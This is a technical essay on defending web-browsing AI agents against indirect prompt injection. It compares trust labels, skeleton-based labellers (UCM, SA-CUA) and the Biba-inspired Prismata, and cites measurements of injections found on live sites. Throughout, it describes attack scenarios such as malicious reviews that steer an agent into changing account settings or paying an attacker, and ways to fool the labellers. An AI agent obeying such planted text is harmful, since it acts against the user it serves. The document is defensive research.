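Nearly every site can be pushed to adopt a security measure, as happened with HTTPS. Browser makers achieved this partly by trying an encrypted connection first and often warning users when a site did not offer one. Makers of web agents could apply similar pressure, for instance by having their agents refuse to enter card details on a shop's site that has no trust labels. But while a browser can test whether a connection is encrypted, an agent has no comparable test for whether a shop has labelled every place where customers can write, so this pressure might produce many labels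 without making them complete.

Zverev and colleagues instead compare trust labels to accessibility information, which sites commonly provide already, and argue that labels would therefore not burden most operators much. Both are added as attributes on elements, but browsers generate much of the accessibility tree automatically. An ordinary HTML button appears there as a button even if its developer gave no thought to accessibility, whereas nothing in HTML records that a paragraph came from a customer. The accessibility information that developers must add by hand is less dependable, which is presumably why OpenAI had to ask site owners for it when launching Atlas.

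One existing attribute does record who wrote something. In 2019 Google introduced `rel="ugc"` ("user-generated content") and asked sites to put it on links in comments and forum posts so that its search engine could treat those links differently. A defence could use this attribute as a clue wherever it appears. But it covers only links, so a malicious review without a link would be unmarked even on a site that followed Google's request perfectly.

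### Why labels would be missing or wrong

The kettle shop would pay for the labels, but they would mostly protect customers who use agents. Most sites still don't use Content Security Policy, even though it protects all their visitors and is therefore easier to justify paying for. Labels could also reduce the shop's advertising income, because an advertisement that UCM has masked cannot persuade an agent to buy anything. The popularity of bot-protection services suggests that other site owners would rather have no agents at all. Shops and travel sites that expect agents to bring them sales have the strongest incentive, so they would probably label their pages first.

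Labels also need upkeep, and Zverev and colleagues acknowledge that this takes effort on dynamic pages. Suppose the kettle shop marks its reviews with a selector that matches the class `review-text`, and a redesign changes the class to `customer-comment`. The selector now matches nothing, but the page still looks right to everyone who checks it. Many sites get too little maintenance for anyone to catch such a mistake. HTTP Archive found that, among servers that name their software in the X-Powered-By header, about one in ten reported version 7.4.33 of the programming language PHP. PHP's developers stopped issuing security fixes for the 7.4 series in 2022.

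Even a diligent site owner cannot label text they have never seen. A shop might load a chat window or an advertising script from another company, which might in turn load scripts from companies the shop has never dealt with. These scripts write into the shop's document after the page has arrived, and Iqbal points out that the owner doesn't control what they add and doesn't always know what it is. Labelling the container where a script is supposed to work would help, because SPIDES applies an element's label to everything inside it. But the script can also write anywhere else in the document, including next to the "Buy now" button.

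Small error rates add up across a site. If an annotator gets each selector right 99% of the time and the errors are independent, the chance that 20 selectors are all correct is 0.99<sup>20</sup>, or about 82%. For the 123 entries that Secure-CUA needed on one shop's administration pages, the chance falls to 29%. A partly labelled site on the user's trusted list can also be more dangerous than an unlisted site, because SPIDES treats any unmarked review there as the shop's own text.

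Finally, a label is reliable only if the site's owner is honest. A fraudulent shop can label its own injection as trusted, so SPIDES ignores labels from sites outside the user's list. Zverev and colleagues suggest that the list could start from public databases of site reputations, which are less likely to include a small shop than a large one. A small shop's owner could label every page correctly and gain nothing until users added the shop to their lists, which gives the owner even less reason to start labeling.

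### Marking a template once for many sites

Most small sites don't write their own templates, which is the best reason to think annotation could reach these sites. If the kettle shop rents its site from a commerce platform, the platform's developers wrote the template that displays reviews. They could add `data-untrusted` to it once and mark the reviews in every shop that uses it. The platform could spread the development cost over all its customers, and it would have more security staff than a shop with three employees.

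Platforms have spread other protections this way. HTTP Archive found a Content Security Policy on 99.99% of sites hosted by the blogging service LiveJournal and on 95.97% of those made with GoDaddy's website builder. HTTP Archive's *Web Almanac* (2025) likewise attributes much of the adoption of new performance features among less popular sites to the default settings of content management systems, the software many sites use to publish pages. WordPress, the most widely used of these systems, even marks some user-written content automatically. Since late 2019 it has added `rel="ugc"` to links in readers' comments, so a blog's owner need not know that the attribute exists.

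Trust labels would be harder to spread than a header, however. A platform can send the same header with every page, but a correct label depends on whose content fills each part of the page. Shop owners often install themes and review widgets by other developers, and the platform's developers cannot mark templates they did not write. They also cannot tell whether the owner wrote a product description or pasted in a supplier's text. Where customers control more of the setup, even a platform's defaults may reach fewer sites. On Microsoft SharePoint, the most common protective header that HTTP Archive listed appears on only 57% of sites.

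A platform's labels also don't show whether the shops it hosts are honest. The platform can correctly mark the reviews on a fraudulent shop's page, and an agent will then trust everything the fraudster wrote on the rest of the page. Platform labels could therefore protect many honest small shops from malicious reviewers, but users would still need some way to decide which shops to trust.

### Lists kept by outsiders

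People other than the owner could also write the labels. Ad blockers have relied on volunteers for years. Lists such as EasyList contain rules that pair a site with a CSS selector, and the ad blocker hides whatever the selector matches. A rule in the same format could mark the kettle shop's reviews:

```
shop.example##.review-text
```

This is almost exactly the information UCM needs. A rule can also leave out the site's name and apply to every site, so one line could cover a popular platform's standard review box. The volunteers don't need the shop's cooperation, so the shop needs no incentive to help.

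But mistakes do less harm in ad blocking. A missed advertisement is a minor nuisance, and anyone who sees it can report it. When a trust list misses a set of reviews, nobody notices until an attack succeeds, and by then someone could have lost an account. Volunteers would also struggle to label pages behind a login. They can open their own order history, but not the administration pages of somebody else's shop, where an agent may have the most power. The list would also become a target, since an attacker who got one rule removed could expose every agent that relied on the list.

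Seip, Markovinović and Hein (2026), in *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use*, have a model, rather than volunteers, write the rules. Their agent, SA-CUA, stores one set of rules for each kind of page. It recognises the kind from the web address, after replacing names and numbers with wildcards. The rules for one forum post therefore also apply to posts in other forums on the same site, while the page that lists the posts gets its own set. If no stored set matches, the model proposes a new one.

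SA-CUA also reverses UCM's default by first masking all of a page's content, then using rules to uncover what the site's operator controls. When a redesign breaks a rule, the agent usually can no longer see a harmless button, whereas under UCM it might start reading malicious reviews. Incomplete rules are therefore much safer, though an overly broad rule could still uncover a review. Seip and colleagues found that merging the rules for different kinds of page could cause such leaks, so SA-CUA keeps them separate. Even with automated rules, the user still has to decide which site owners to trust and list their domains.

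### What surveys of live sites have found

How much the missing annotations matter depends partly on where attackers plant injections. For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses in an October 2025 snapshot from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They looked for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injections, then reviewed the matches to exclude tutorials, news articles and other harmless uses. This left 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. Data from two services that scan internet servers directly brought the total to 15,387 injections. These figures are minimums because the search could not find injections with unfamiliar wording.

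The Common Crawl results also show who wrote the injections:

| Who wrote it | Injections | Pages | Sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| The site's operator | 9,731 | 7,491 | 179 |
| Contributors of job adverts, listings and similar content | 2,124 | 2,058 | 25 |
| Users, in comments and posts | 220 | 127 | 81 |

Site operators wrote about 81% of the injections, and trust labels don't protect against these because they assume that the operator is honest. Most of these injections were probably not meant to harm an agent's user. Across the whole collection, the most common aim was to make an AI system produce garbage, and many other injections were meant to forbid the reuse of a site's content or to expose bots. Only 13 were meant to extract secrets. More than half of the operators' injections were in HTTP headers, which are not part of the DOM, the accessibility tree or a screenshot, so an agent that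 reads only those views would not see them.

The other two rows describe the attacker that annotation is designed to stop, and they partly support the case for annotation. Of the 2,185 pages where someone other than the operator had planted an injection, 94% were on 25 sites, and would be covered if those sites' operators marked their contributors' text. The remaining 127 pages were spread over 81 sites, which is much closer to the long-tail problem that Villa and Tan describe.

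Khodayari and colleagues also tested 100 sampled injections on 13 models by asking each model to summarise the page containing the injection. The models followed the injected instructions 3.9% of the time when they received the page as plain text and 1.1% of the time when they received either its HTML or a snapshot of its structure. The models only wrote summaries, so these tests do not show how often an agent that can click and buy would follow such instructions.

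Two security teams reported similar material in 2026. In April, Google reported that its own search of Common Crawl had found pranks, attempts to promote a business in AI answers, instructions meant to keep AI systems away, and a few attempts at theft or destruction. Most came from individual site authors who seemed to be experimenting or joking. Malicious injections rose 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, although Google did not say how many there were.

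In March, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published twelve cases of prompt injection from its own monitoring. The sources included personal pages, a spa's website, a site impersonating a betting company and a page that tried to make an agent buy running shoes. Some had serious aims, such as getting an agent to send $5,000 to the attacker's PayPal account. In most cases, the person who planted the injection appears to have run the site, so an annotation-based defence could help only by refusing to trust the site at all.

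Khodayari and colleagues found low injection rates among the 10,000 most popular domains and the highest concentration between ranks 100,000 and one million. Rates were raised on job listing, web hosting and shopping sites, including some of the more popular ones, and comparatively low on banking and air travel sites. If trust labels spread as other security measures have, they would be most common on popular sites, where injections are rarest.

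These surveys all provide little evidence about the attacks that WASP simulates, in which one user of a site targets another user's logged-in agent. Common Crawl skips pages behind logins and most social media, where an agent can read private messages and change account settings. The low counts on popular sites may partly be due to these omissions.

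## Finding untrusted regions from a page with its text removed

If the kettle shop doesn't label its page, a language model could try to. But a labeller (the model or rule set that decides which elements are trusted) runs into the web entanglement problem if it reads the whole page, because a malicious reviewer can write text to manipulate the labeller as well as the agent. If a review causes the labeller to attribute the whole review panel to the shop, every review in the panel would reach the agent unmasked. Iqbal criticises model-made labels for this reason.

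One remedy is to delete the page's text before the labeller sees the page. This leaves a skeleton of nested elements with their tags, class names and other attributes. On most sites the developers wrote nearly all of the skeleton, and customers can only add text to it. Nikolić and colleagues point out that sites usually display comments or reviews through dedicated components, which leave recognisable patterns of tags and class names. The labeller can use these patterns to find comments and reviews without reading them.

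### How UCM labels a page automatically

UCM normally masks whatever the site's owner has marked as untrusted. For sites whose owners mark nothing, Nikolić and colleagues built a program that produces the marks. An automated browser first loads the page, including any content that scripts add later. The program then removes what a visitor would see. It replaces each piece of text with a placeholder that gives only its length, and replaces image names and descriptions with fixed words. It also blanks out the parts of links that users may have written, and deletes scripts, styles and vector graphics. One of the kettle's reviews might look like this before cleaning:

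```
<div class="review-card">
  <h3 class="review-title">Good for small kitchens</h3>
  <img src="/photos/kettle-on-hob.jpg" alt="Kettle on a hob">
  <p class="review-text">Boils fast, but the lid is stiff.</p>
  <a href="/review/good-for-small-kitchens/8812">Read more</a>
</div>
```

And like this afterwards:

```
<div class="review-card">
  <h3 class="review-title">[text:length:23]</h3>
  <img src="[image]" alt="[image]">
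  <p class="review-text">[text:length:33]</p>
  <a href="/review/[topic]/[id]">[text:length:9]</a>
</div>
```

The program also has to remove the shop's own text, because it cannot yet distinguish that text from untrusted text. The heading "Customer reviews", probably the best clue on the page, becomes `[text:length:16]`, so the labeller has to rely on class names such as `review-card`.

The labeller (Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the tests) reads the cleaned page and returns CSS selectors for the untrusted parts, such as `.review-text`. It is instructed to choose small elements that contain only untrusted content, and to leave out menus, buttons and scores that the site calculates. In two further rounds, the labeller sees the selectors it has proposed so far and looks for anything it missed. UCM then applies the selectors to the original page and masks every element they match.

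Cleaning the page leaves an attacker few ways to influence the labeller. A reviewer still controls the length and number of their reviews, but can hardly express an instruction that way. Attributes are a more realistic route, because the cleaned page keeps IDs, class names and custom `data-` attributes. Some sites build an element's ID from a heading that a user typed, so some of the user's words could still reach the labeller.

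### What the labeller missed on three sites

To test the labeller, Nikolić and colleagues compared its selectors with their own hand-written ones on Booking.com, Reddit and GitLab. They counted element types, where a type is a combination of tag and class name. The percentages below are shares of all the types that the model or the researchers marked as untrusted, averaged over three runs:

| Site | Marked by both | Marked only by the model | Marked only by the researchers | F1 |
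|---|---|---|---|---|
| Booking.com | 78.4% | 15.8% | 5.8% | 0.879 |
| Reddit | 99.3% | 0.7% | 0.0% | 0.997 |
| GitLab | 72.4% | 19.2% | 8.5% | 0.840 |

F1 is a score between 0 and 1 that penalises missed types and needlessly masked types equally. With TP, FP and FN for the three percentages in order, it is:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

For GitLab, this gives 144.8 / 172.5, or about 0.84. The researchers marked 80.9% of the types as untrusted (72.4% + 8.5%). The model missed 8.5 of those 80.9 points, or about one untrusted type in ten. About a fifth of the types it marked as untrusted were trusted.

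Masking a trusted element might hide a button the agent needs, but missing an untrusted one might expose the agent to an injection. In UCM's tests, a single missing label let some attacks through. F1 is therefore a poor measure of safety, and the share of missed types is more informative.

The result on Booking.com is encouraging for unfamiliar sites. Most of the site's class names are meaningless strings such as `ss133neaa`, which many modern sites generate automatically, but the model still found most of the boundaries from the page's layout and a few meaningful attributes.

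The scoring makes the results harder to interpret. A type that appears once counts as much as one that appears a hundred times, so the table does not show how much untrusted text the agent would still see. The scoring also accepts a match between a parent element and its child. If the researchers marked a whole post and the model marked only the paragraph inside it, the model gets full credit. This is reasonable when the paragraph contains all the user's text, but it could hide an error when the post also displays a username or caption.

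The method also still needs some annotation, because the prompt includes a short description of each site. The one for Booking.com explains that property owners and guests write the listings, descriptions and reviews and upload the photos. The follow-up prompts also include a site-specific reminder of what to look for. Writing a sentence or two is much less work than writing 15 to 30 selectors, and another model could perhaps do it, but Nikolić and colleagues report no test without the descriptions. They state in a conference abstract for the same work that a page's structure "alone suffices to identify untrusted regions". This claim seems too strong, given the descriptions and the GitLab result.

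Choudhary and colleagues suggest that automatic labelling could replace the hand-written rules in Secure-CUA, but a labeller that misses a tenth of GitLab's untrusted types would violate the assumption behind their security proof.

### Starting from a masked screen

Seip and colleagues' agent, SA-CUA, also uses a labeller that works from a skeleton. SA-CUA masks the whole page by default, so this labeller identifies trusted content to uncover. The browser's toolbar and address bar always stay visible.

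SA-CUA reads the accessibility tree rather than the DOM so that it can also operate desktop programs, but the tree is incomplete and sometimes wrong. Booking.com, for example, hides its visible prices from the tree, and Amazon's tree places a grid of products beneath a legal notice. Masking by default suits such a source because anything on the screen that has no entry in the tree stays masked.

Seip and colleagues define a region as user-generated if anyone other than the site's operator can change what it displays. The kettle's average rating counts as user-generated because each new review can change it, even though the shop calculates it. On a forum post, the time of posting is user-generated, but the word "created" in front of it is not. This definition is broader than UCM's and covers some content that could not carry an injection. However, it is easier to apply consistently, because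 whether a field could carry an instruction depends on details that labellers easily get wrong. For instance, GitHub offers eight fixed emoji reactions, while GitLab lets users add custom ones.

The labeller makes one set of rules for each kind of page, in four steps:

1. The model receives only the site's host name and category, and describes who runs the site and where users can write.
2. It receives the skeleton, in which lengths replace all names and text, and proposes rules for what to trust.
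3. It learns how many elements each rule covers, and of what kinds, and revises the rules.
4. It reads the text that each rule would uncover and checks whether the operator wrote all of it.

The first step replaces the hand-written description in UCM's prompt. A model may know a lot about Booking.com from its training, but it would have to guess where customers can write on a small shop's site. A rule for the kettle page, adapted from one of Seip and colleagues' examples, might look like this:

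```
container   landmark, class "shop-header"
verdict     trusted
note        top bar with the links 'Account settings' and 'Basket'
```

The rule uncovers the container and everything inside it, although it can list exceptions.

The last step may be open to prompt injection too, because the model reads text that an attacker may have written. To limit the damage, SA-CUA lets this check delete rules but never add them. A malicious review therefore cannot cause more of the page to be trusted, but it might lead the model to keep a bad rule it would otherwise have deleted.

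This risk matters because the check catches leaks. When Seip and colleagues tested the rules proposed by GPT-5.6-Luna without the check, six of 6,467 untrusted free-text elements stayed visible. With the check, none did, but the share of trusted elements that SA-CUA hid rose from about 55% to 62%. The tests used a collection of labelled screens and did not include reviews written to fool the check.

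Masking every rating and price would make many pages useless, so SA-CUA uncovers some short values even when a third party supplied them. It uncovers a value only if the whole text matches one of 24 patterns for things like prices, dates, durations, file sizes and ratings. The patterns allow only a fixed list of words and reject look-alike characters from other alphabets. SA-CUA also keeps a matching value masked if its neighbours in the same row or column would be uncovered too, since an attacker could split a message across several cells. A price that passes these tests can still be false, even though it cannot contain an instruction.

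### How the two labellers compare

Seip and colleagues labelled 160 saved screens by hand, from 18 web domains and 13 desktop programs. The live sites included Booking.com, Amazon, GitHub, Wikipedia, Stack Overflow and The New York Times. They also used local copies of GitLab, a Reddit-like forum, the file-sharing service ownCloud and the chat service Rocket.Chat. UCM's method needs a DOM, so the comparison uses only the 115 web screens:

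| Model that wrote the rules | Method | Untrusted free text left visible | Trusted content hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | SA-CUA | 0% | 76.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | UCM's automatic labelling | 44.1% | 5.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | SA-CUA | 0% | 56.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | UCM's automatic labelling | 36.7% | 4.7% |

UCM's method did much worse here than in its own tests, where it missed at most about a tenth of the untrusted types on any site. The results are hard to compare directly because Seip and colleagues used different models, more sites and a broader definition of untrusted content. They also counted individual elements instead of types, so an error that affects every comment on a long page counts far more in their figures. Even so, the method left over a third of untrusted text visible with two capable models, so it cannot support a security guarantee.

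SA-CUA leaked nothing, but a completely black screen would also leak nothing, and with Qwen3.8-27B, SA-CUA hid about three quarters of what the sites' operators had written. The stronger model hid noticeably less of it without leaking more, so better models may hide even less.

The rules also have to work on pages the labeller has never seen. Seip and colleagues tested rules written for one page on other pages from the same site. When the two pages were of the same kind, such as two forum posts, the rules exposed no untrusted free text, but they hid 63.8% of trusted content instead of 56.3%. When the pages were of different kinds, the rules exposed 4.8% of the untrusted free text.

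Reusing the rules also reduces token use. Writing one set takes about 59,000 input tokens on average, less than a fifth of what SA-CUA uses for a single task, so an agent could feasibly write new rules for each unfamiliar site.

### Checking a value before acting on it

UCM's main weakness is that masking alone does not stop an attacker from making a quarantined model report a false value. SA-CUA initially hides the quarantined model's answer from its main model. The main model can pass the hidden answer to the user, but before it can read the answer or use it in a consequential action, SA-CUA must endorse the answer by confirming it against an independent source.

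The value must not influence its own check. A component that has not seen the value works out what it should be from trusted sources, such as the user's instruction, a contact list, an approved website or the main model's knowledge. Ordinary code then compares this expected value with the actual one. An attacker can make the comparison fail, but cannot argue for a false value, as they could if a model judged whether the value looked right.

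In one test, the user asks for a plugin for the text editor Vim and points the agent to a forum thread. The attacker has posted a reply there that links to a malicious copy, whose owner's name differs from the real owner's by one letter. The quarantined model reads the false address, but SA-CUA does not endorse it because it doesn't match the address the main model recalled. The agent then confirms the recalled address in GitHub's index and installs the genuine plugin.

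SA-CUA accepts a package name it finds in Ubuntu's software archive, because only trusted maintainers can add packages there. A listing on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, is not enough, since anyone can register a name. Seip and colleagues also use GitHub as a reference because some tasks would otherwise be impossible, although its users could in principle manipulate it.

Some values have no independent source. In one banking task, the user asks the agent to pay a supermarket, but SA-CUA cannot make the payment because the supermarket's account number appears only in the untrusted transaction history, so it cannot confirm the number. SA-CUA also cannot buy the kettle for the user who wants it only if buyers find it quiet, because the only evidence is in the untrusted reviews. It can still report what the reviewers wrote.

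With Qwen3.8-27B as the main model, the task results were as follows. An attack counts as successful if it worked in any of three runs:

| Tests | Attacks that succeeded: no defence | Attacks that succeeded: SA-CUA | Tasks completed: no defence | Tasks completed: SA-CUA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 tasks adapted from WASP | 4.8% | 0% | 81.7% | 88.9% |
| 65 tasks whose instructions are mixed with an injection | 46.2% | 0% | 95.4% | 86.2% |
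| 78 tasks with a false value | 43.6% | 0% | 53.4% | 50.9% |
| 36 desktop tasks, no attack | – | – | 58.3% | 30.6% |
| 99 tasks on UCM's ten test websites, no attack | – | – | 90.9% | 50.5% |

Before starting, SA-CUA rejects tasks that are too vague to check, such as "follow the instructions on screen", and asks the user for more detail. This helped it in the second group, because it automatically received a clearer version of each task it rejected, while the undefended agent had to work with the vague one.

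To test what endorsement contributes, Seip and colleagues removed it, along with the rule that blocks clicks on masked regions. In a single run, the attack success rate rose to only 1.5% in the second group and 3.8% in the third. The third group's rate stayed low even though they had designed its false values to pass restricted questions like UCM's. They attribute the low rates to masking, which still hid the injected instructions.

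The last two rows of the table show SA-CUA's drawbacks. When there was no attack, it completed little more than half as many tasks as the undefended agent. On the same ten websites, Nikolić and colleagues found that agents using UCM with complete hand-written labels completed almost as many tasks as undefended agents, though they tested different agent models. SA-CUA also used 4.2 times as many tokens per successful task as the undefended agent, after allowing for the discount on repeated text.

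### Exposing too much or hiding too much

If UCM's labeller misses something, the agent may read an injection, whereas a miss by SA-CUA's labeller only hides content, though this can still stop a task. In Seip and colleagues' tests, the agent failed to sort flights by price because SA-CUA had masked the control. In other tasks, the agent identified the button it needed but could not find it among the masked elements. Users who often run into such failures may turn the defence off.

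Untrusted text can still leak through masking by default, because a rule trusts everything inside a container. If the kettle shop later adds its latest review to the top bar, the existing rule will uncover it. Seip and colleagues use two safeguards against some of these leaks. SA-CUA ignores any rule that would uncover more than half of a page's elements, and it masks a trusted element if its text also appears in an untrusted one. The second safeguard would catch the review in the top bar on the kettle's own page, where the review also appears further down, but not on pages without the review panel. It might also let a reviewer hide the shop's "Buy now" button by writing those words in a review, which would block the purchase but not redirect it.

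Third-party scripts are a problem for both defaults. Iqbal notes that text such a script adds to the shop's document counts as the shop's own unless a label or some clue in the markup shows otherwise. If an advertising script adds a plain paragraph with no distinctive class name, UCM's labeller may well miss it. SA-CUA would normally keep the paragraph masked, unless the script wrote it inside a container that a rule already marks as trusted.

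A skeleton also contains little information about privacy. Zverev and colleagues argue that only a site's operator can supply the labels that a security policy needs. The results above suggest that their view is too pessimistic for labels that separate the operator's text from other people's, at least for a defence that can tolerate hiding a lot. Their argument is more convincing for labels that specify who may read something, because a class name rarely reveals which other sites may receive a customer's address. SA-CUA does not try to infer this, and Seip and colleagues acknowledge that their agent could still post private information in public.

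SA-CUA also needs some information about particular sites. For some applications, Seip and colleagues wrote small adapters that specify where to find controls whose IDs a model could not determine, such as the message box in Rocket.Chat. The agent can visit only domains on the user's trusted list, so a user who wants to compare kettle prices at thirty small shops would first have to decide whether to trust each owner.

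## Judging each element by its ancestors in the page

UCM's automatic labeller and SA-CUA both delete a page's text so that an attacker cannot use it to influence the labels. Villa and Tan's defence, Prismata, keeps the text and controls the order in which a model reads it. The model judges each element by its critical path, the chain of elements from the top of the DOM down to that element. It has to decide who controls a part of the page before it reads what is inside.

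### Biba's integrity rules

The idea comes from military computing. Earlier rules had dealt with leaks, but MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), which Kenneth Biba wrote for the US Air Force, is about sabotage of information. The two problems need different protection. For example, anyone might safely read a database of transport routes, but the wrong person could do great damage by changing it before a national emergency.

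Biba gave each program and each stored file an integrity level, written il, which expresses how far others can rely on it. Under the strict version of the policy, a program s and a file o must satisfy two conditions:

- s may read o only if il(s) ≤ il(o)
- s may change o only if il(o) ≤ il(s)

The usual summary is "no reading down, no writing up". A further rule lets one program call another only if the second program's level is no higher than the first's. Otherwise an untrustworthy program could get a trustworthy one to write on its behalf, as a malicious reviewer does with a shopper's agent.

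The rules work because a program can carry information from one file to another only if the source file ranks at least as high as the program and the program ranks at least as high as the destination. The destination therefore never ranks above the source, however many transfers are chained together.

MITRE's report attaches a condition to this guarantee, which is that somebody must have assigned the levels properly. The strict rules also put many files out of a program's reach. A variant, the low-water-mark policy, lets a program read anything but then lowers its level to that of the least trustworthy thing it has read:

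il′(s) = min(il(s), il(o))

Biba found this variant's behaviour "rather disagreeable" because a program that reads one bad file can lose the right to change the files it needs, and must restart to regain it. SPIDES's running label has the same drawback.

An undefended agent on the kettle page breaks both strict rules when it reads a malicious review and then changes the customer's email address. But the rules are hard to apply there. The Air Force could base its levels on how far it trusted each person, but a shop's page arrives with no levels, and a model that reads the whole page to assign them already breaks the rule against reading down. The levels also have to apply to parts of a page. Biba noted that controlling access only to whole files cannot protect parts of a file, and web origins are too coarse for the same reason.

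### Reading one layer at a time

Prismata assigns the levels with a procedure Villa and Tan call Biba parsing. A language model starts at the top of a critical path and receives one more element at each step, while the software hides everything beside and beneath it. The model labels the element according to who controls it, and the software locks that label before revealing the next element down. Once the model finds a sign that somebody else's content is about to begin, the software gives everything underneath the same label without running the model again.

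For the review on the kettle page, the steps might look like this:

```
element                                   label
body                                      shop
  main                                    shop
    section, class "customer-reviews"     users (the model stops here)
      p                                   users (inherited)
        'Boils fast, but the lid ...'     users (inherited)
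```

The model labels the review without seeing its text, so the reviewer can't use that text to get a better label. The class name `customer-reviews`, which the shop's developers chose for their own purposes, serves as an annotation.

Both of Biba's strict rules have a counterpart here. The model stops where untrusted content begins, and nothing deeper in the page can change a label the model has already assigned higher up. Labels can only fall as the model moves deeper into the page, as levels do under the low-water-mark policy. If a reviewer makes part of a review look like an official notice from the shop, that part still counts as the reviewer's.

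Judging an element only by its ancestors reduces accuracy somewhat. Villa and Tan accept that a model that could also read an element's children might label it better. The model also can't read the elements next to it or next to its ancestors. Villa and Tan list visible headings such as "Reviews" among the clues that Prismata uses, but a heading normally sits next to the reviews in the DOM, not above them. On the kettle page, the word "Reviews" would therefore help only if the shop had also put it in the container's name. Villa and Tan expect many sites to have such names, because modern ways of building pages encourage them and search engines reward clear structure. However, Booking.com is a large site that lacks them, because its class names are generated automatically.

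### What each part of Prismata decides

Origin labels alone do not make the page safe, because an agent that has read a malicious review could still click the shop's own link to the account settings. Prismata therefore also restricts the agent to what the task needs, and divides the work among three uses of a language model and ordinary code.

A policy model receives the user's task and nothing from the page. It decides whose content the agent needs. If the task is "order the steel kettle", it could keep the shop's content and drop what customers and advertisers wrote.

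An action gate receives the task and the critical path of one control, and decides whether the task calls for using that control. Biba parsing supplies a second opinion based on who controls the element. Each assigns the element e a capability, such as read-only or read-and-write, and Prismata takes the lower of the two:

cap(e) = min(cap<sub>gate</sub>(e), cap<sub>biba</sub>(e))

The code then removes unneeded content from the agent's view and rejects any action that exceeds an element's capability. The kettle order might come out as follows:

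| Element | Who controls it | Does the task need it? | What the agent can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Buy now" | Shop | Yes | Read and click |
| "Account settings" | Shop | No | Read only |
| The review | Customers | No | Nothing, because Prismata removes it |
| The advertisement for descaling tablets | Advertiser | No | Nothing, because Prismata removes it |

A malicious reviewer would have to get past two of these decisions. If the labeller mistakenly left the review visible, the agent might well try to open the account settings, but the code would reject the click.

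Villa and Tan say this enforcement is impossible to bypass because every action names an element and no action can run arbitrary code. That is true of clicking and typing, but their list of actions also includes switching tabs, sending the user a message and, in the WASP tests only, going straight to a web address. These actions name no element, so a capability attached to an element cannot govern them. For them, protection depends mainly on keeping the injection out of the agent's view.

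### Where an injection can lie

Villa and Tan's security argument depends on where the attacker's text is relative to the control the attacker wants the agent to use. There are three possibilities.

In the reviewer's attack on the account settings, the path to the settings link runs through the body of the page and the shop's header, not through the review, so it is the same whether or not the review contains an injection. The action gate and Biba parsing receive only this path from the page, so the review cannot change the result of either.

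The injection can also lie on the path to an element, below an ancestor that signals untrusted content. Suppose the shop lets customers put links in their reviews, and a malicious reviewer writes one that looks like a checkout step. The path to that link includes the reviewer's words, so the action gate processes them and may wrongly classify the link as required for the order. But Biba parsing has already fixed the label at the `customer-reviews` section, before processing any of those words, and could give the link a read-only capability. Prismata takes the lower of the two capabilities, so the link would then stay read-only even if the gate misclassifies it.

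Finally, the injection can lie on the path with nothing above it to suggest that an outsider wrote it. For example, an advertising script might add a plain box to the shop's main column, with a description in the box's attributes and a button inside. Both models then read the advertiser's words while deciding what the button may do. They may still decide correctly, but this is no longer guaranteed. The words still cannot raise the capability of elements outside the box, such as the account-settings link, because they lie only on paths that run through the box.

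The argument shows that an attacker cannot influence certain labels, but not that those labels are correct. Even without interference, the action gate might wrongly classify the account settings as necessary for ordering a kettle because they contain the delivery address. Iqbal objects more generally that inferred labels rest on a model's judgment.

### How often nothing warns the labeller

Villa and Tan surveyed 5,664 saved pages to find out how often an injection could lie on a path with no warning in the elements above it. Half the pages came from Common Crawl and half from Mind2Web, a collection of recorded browsing tasks. The Common Crawl half has one labelled page from each of 2,832 domains, out of the 10,000 most popular domains they started with.

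A language model first flagged every element controlled by someone other than the site's developers. This produced 90,408 untrusted paths, 65,416 of them on the Mind2Web pages. A second model then read each path from the top and looked for the first point where the page's structure indicated untrusted content.

| Untrusted paths | Number | Share of all untrusted paths | Share of those with a control beneath |
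|---|---|---|---|
| All | 90,408 | 100% | – |
| With something to click or fill in beneath | 1,086 | 1.2% | 100% |
| Of these, without a warning cue | 94 | 0.10% | 8.7% |
| Of these, not ordinary links | 15 | 0.017% | 1.4% |

About one in twelve of the paths where the unguarded case can arise has no warning cue. Villa and Tan conclude that the case is rare, at 0.10% of paths, but most of the paths they count belong to plain text with no control beneath it, where the case cannot arise.

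Agents also read whole pages, which contain many paths. If the 94 paths are all on different pages, 1.7% of the surveyed pages contain one. An agent that reads ten surveyed pages, chosen independently, would then have about a 15% chance of encountering at least one of the 94 paths, and a 2.6% chance of encountering at least one of the 15 that are not links. These are upper limits because several of the paths may share a page. An attacker would also still need to control the text at one of those paths.

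Villa and Tan reduce the number of dangerous paths from 94 to 15 by excluding 79 links. They exclude links within the same site because, under good web practice, such links should only fetch a page and never change anything. They exclude links to other sites because those fall outside the kind of attack that Prismata addresses. But some sites break with good practice and let a link log the user out or cancel a subscription. Excluding links to other sites is also hard to reconcile with Villa and Tan's own attack tests, in which clicking a link to a malicious site counts as a successful attack. By that standard, the number of dangerous paths is between 15 and 94.

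Another weakness is that models did the labelling. Villa and Tan adjusted the first model's instructions until its answers fit pages they had checked by hand, but the survey has no error rate for the final labels. The errors may well be in the cases that matter most. For example, if the first model mistook an advertisement for the developers' own work, that advertisement would never be counted. It is also unclear whether the survey counts an untrusted element that is itself a control, such as an advertisement that is a single link. If it counts only controls inside untrusted elements, the figure of 1,086 is too low.

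### Deciding what a task needs

The policy model and the action gate apply the principle of least privilege, under which a program should have only the permissions its job requires. Saltzer and Schroeder set out the principle in 1975 in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. Prismata treats each task as a separate job. The customer's account may be able to cancel orders and change passwords, but an agent ordering a kettle needs neither permission.

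Organisations rarely achieve this with ordinary software. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites one analysis of cloud services in which accounts used only 1% of their permissions, and another in which 99.8% of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows had more permissions than they needed. Agents offer a new opportunity because a model can work out the permissions for each task from the task's text.

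*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) tested how well models can do this on tasks from a fictional company. There were 15 possible permissions, such as reading a database or sending email outside the company. On 100 test tasks, Claude Haiku 4.5 granted at least one unnecessary permission 42% of the time and withheld a necessary one 11% of the time. A much smaller model that Noyan had trained for the purpose granted unnecessary permissions on 23% of tasks and withheld necessary ones on 21%.

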